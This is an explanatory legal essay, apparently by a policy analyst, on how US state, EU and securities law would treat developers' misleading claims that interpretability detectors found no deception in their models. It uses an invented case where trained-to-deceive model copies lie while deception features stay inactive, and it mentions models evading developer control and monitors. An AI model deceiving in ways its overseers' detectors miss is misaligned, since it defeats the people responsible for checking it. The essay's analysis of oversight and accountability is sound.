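Legal rules about misleading statements depend heavily on what the speaker knew, so the following invented example varies the developers' knowledge and keeps their claim the same. In March, three developers each release a model and report that they found no active deception features in 10,000 working sessions. Each cites this as evidence that its model is unlikely to escape the developer's control. In June, researchers train copies of the models to deceive, and the features stay inactive while the copies lie.

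- Alder had never tried its detector on a model with a known flaw.
- Birch had tried it, knew that it caught one deceptive model in five, and left this out.
- Chestnut had tried it on several kinds of deception, published the catch rates and named the kinds it had not tested. The copy in June used one of those.

The March sentence is literally true in every case, because no deception features were active. But they would have been inactive even if the model had been lying. The legal question is whether the sentence misled people about the risk, which depends partly on what the developer put alongside it.

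### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

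The ban can apply only if the sentence concerns catastrophic risk. The act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of these is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The ban would almost certainly not cover a feature reading about flattery, but it probably covers a reading that supports a claim about loss of control, even if the sentence never mentions a catastrophe.

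Birch has the weakest defence. It let readers treat an all-clear as strong evidence when it knew the evidence was weak, so it would struggle to show good faith. Chestnut has a strong defence, because anyone who read its report could see the gap that the June experiment exposed. Anthropic's July account of what Claude believed is somewhat like Chestnut's report, because the same document included transcript evidence against that account. That makes it harder to argue that readers were misled.

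Alder is the difficult case, and probably the most common one. It may have believed every word, but the exception also requires the statement to be reasonable. In 2023, a developer could perhaps have relied on an untested detector without knowing better. By 2026, researchers had shown repeatedly that SAEs miss rare concepts and that lie detectors fail on lies unlike their training examples. A court could still excuse Alder if it had plenty of other evidence and presented the features as a minor part of it. If Alder's safety case depended on the reading, its failure to test that reading would be much harder to excuse.

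Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies to large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) and is capped at $1 million per violation. That sum would matter little to a company of that size, though the lawsuit and the documents it made public might matter more. The Attorney General has been willing to sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which it describes as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The allegations that ITPro quotes concern the models' conduct and the company's culture, not a reading of the models' activations.

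### Correcting the record in California

SB 53 sets no deadline for correcting a published report on a model that is already in use. A large developer must publish risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Chestnut's next official document could therefore be some time away, and it might concern a different model.

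Repeating the old sentence is riskier than leaving it alone. From June, all three developers know that their detectors can miss deception. If Alder quotes the March result without qualification in a July risk report, it is making a new statement and can no longer claim that it didn't know. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to correct the March card too, because the longer the claim stays on the company's website and helps sell the model, the harder it is to excuse as an old mistake.

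Critical safety incidents have their own deadlines. A developer must report one within 15 days of discovering it, and has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The June experiment doesn't qualify, because the researchers trained the copies to deceive. If the company then searched its records and found that the released model had been evading its monitors, that discovery might well start the 15-day period.

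The act may help outsiders learn about a case like Birch's. Developers can redact trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. They also cannot retaliate against an employee responsible for assessing these risks who reports a suspected violation to the Attorney General. That protection is for employees, so an assessor who works inside the company but is paid by Apollo or METR would presumably have to rely on the terms of the assessment agreement.

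### New York

New York's amended RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it along California's lines. The state's Attorney General will be able to sue large developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer that repeats a discredited claim risks a somewhat larger penalty than in California.

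Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A short deadline tends to produce early explanations like Anthropic's in July, but a developer can meet it by describing what the model did without making claims about the model's beliefs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports, which might give the state a regular chance to follow up on earlier claims.

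### The European Union

The EU has more detailed rules, which treat the duty to correct errors separately from the question of blame. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods and to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can show compliance. Those that follow its safety chapter submit a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, which regulates these models for the European Commission.

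The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and includes any reports from independent external evaluators. It must also give the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If a developer relied on deception features, an honest list of those conditions would almost certainly have to include the features turning out to miss deception.

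The Code does not require a feature reading, and it mentions model internals mainly in connection with what evaluators need for their work. Apollo Research notes that adequate access for in-house evaluators includes chains of thought and, as appropriate, activations. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that have searched for qualified evaluators without success. Apollo wants the authorities to issue guidelines on what state-of-the-art access means for external evaluators. Without them, a developer could satisfy the rule by hiring an excellent evaluator and giving it only chat access to the model.

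Under Measure 7.6 of the safety chapter, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Examples of such grounds include developments that undermine the external validity of its evaluations, meaning how far their results carry over to real use. The June experiment is one of these. Alder, Birch and Chestnut would all have to update their reports if their justifications depended on the reading, although Chestnut did nothing wrong. They might not have to if they could reach the same conclusion without it, from other evidence.

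The update must follow "within a reasonable amount of time", and the AI Office should receive it within five business days of its completion. What is reasonable will depend on how much testing the developer has to redo. Checking whether the detector misses other kinds of deception might take months. In the meantime, the developer could spend an afternoon adding a sentence to disclose that the detector missed deception in June. The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office, but the Code requires only summaries for the public, so customers may not see the correction at the same time.

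Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers under Article 101 of the Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, and breaching the Act's substantive duties, including the duty to evaluate properly. Birch could already be fined for breaching its duties, and also for supplying incomplete or misleading information if it left out its one-in-five catch rate when the Commission asked about its methods. Alder's liability would depend on whether a competent developer would have tested the detector.

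The Commission can check the developer's answer under Article 92, which lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Those words seem broad enough to cover activations and a trained SAE. To use the power this way, officials would need people who know how to plant a flaw and measure whether a detector finds it. Most of those people work for developers or for the few organisations that developers already invite in.

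### Federal commitments and investors

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under that agreement. If six METR employees with broad access at Anthropic and six weeks of Transluce's time at OpenAI both satisfy the White House agreement, it has little effect on whether anyone can check a feature reading. A federal evaluator could settle the June case only if it had the right to obtain the detector, run it on models with planted flaws and publish the result.

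Apollo suggests that the US government could write evaluation standards into its procurement of AI for high-stakes government work. An agency would probably learn more by requiring a developer to measure its detector's catch rate before the agency buys the model than by suing afterwards.

OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish, according to one of the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit as soon as it became public. But if a system card contains a false claim, users go on relying on it during the delay.

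Investors may have a stronger remedy than users. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for untrue statements of material fact in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, and for omissions that make the document misleading. Buyers of the shares don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An overstated claim about interpretability would count only if it was material (important to a reasonable investor). It might well be material for a company whose customers pay for safe models and whose regulators insist on them.

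Most such claims are phrased as opinions, such as "we believe our tools would reveal a deceptive model". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement in context. An investor who read Birch's opinion would assume that Birch had good reason to trust its tools, and would want to know that they had missed four out of five deceptive models. Alder's investors would probably assume that someone had tested Alder's tools.
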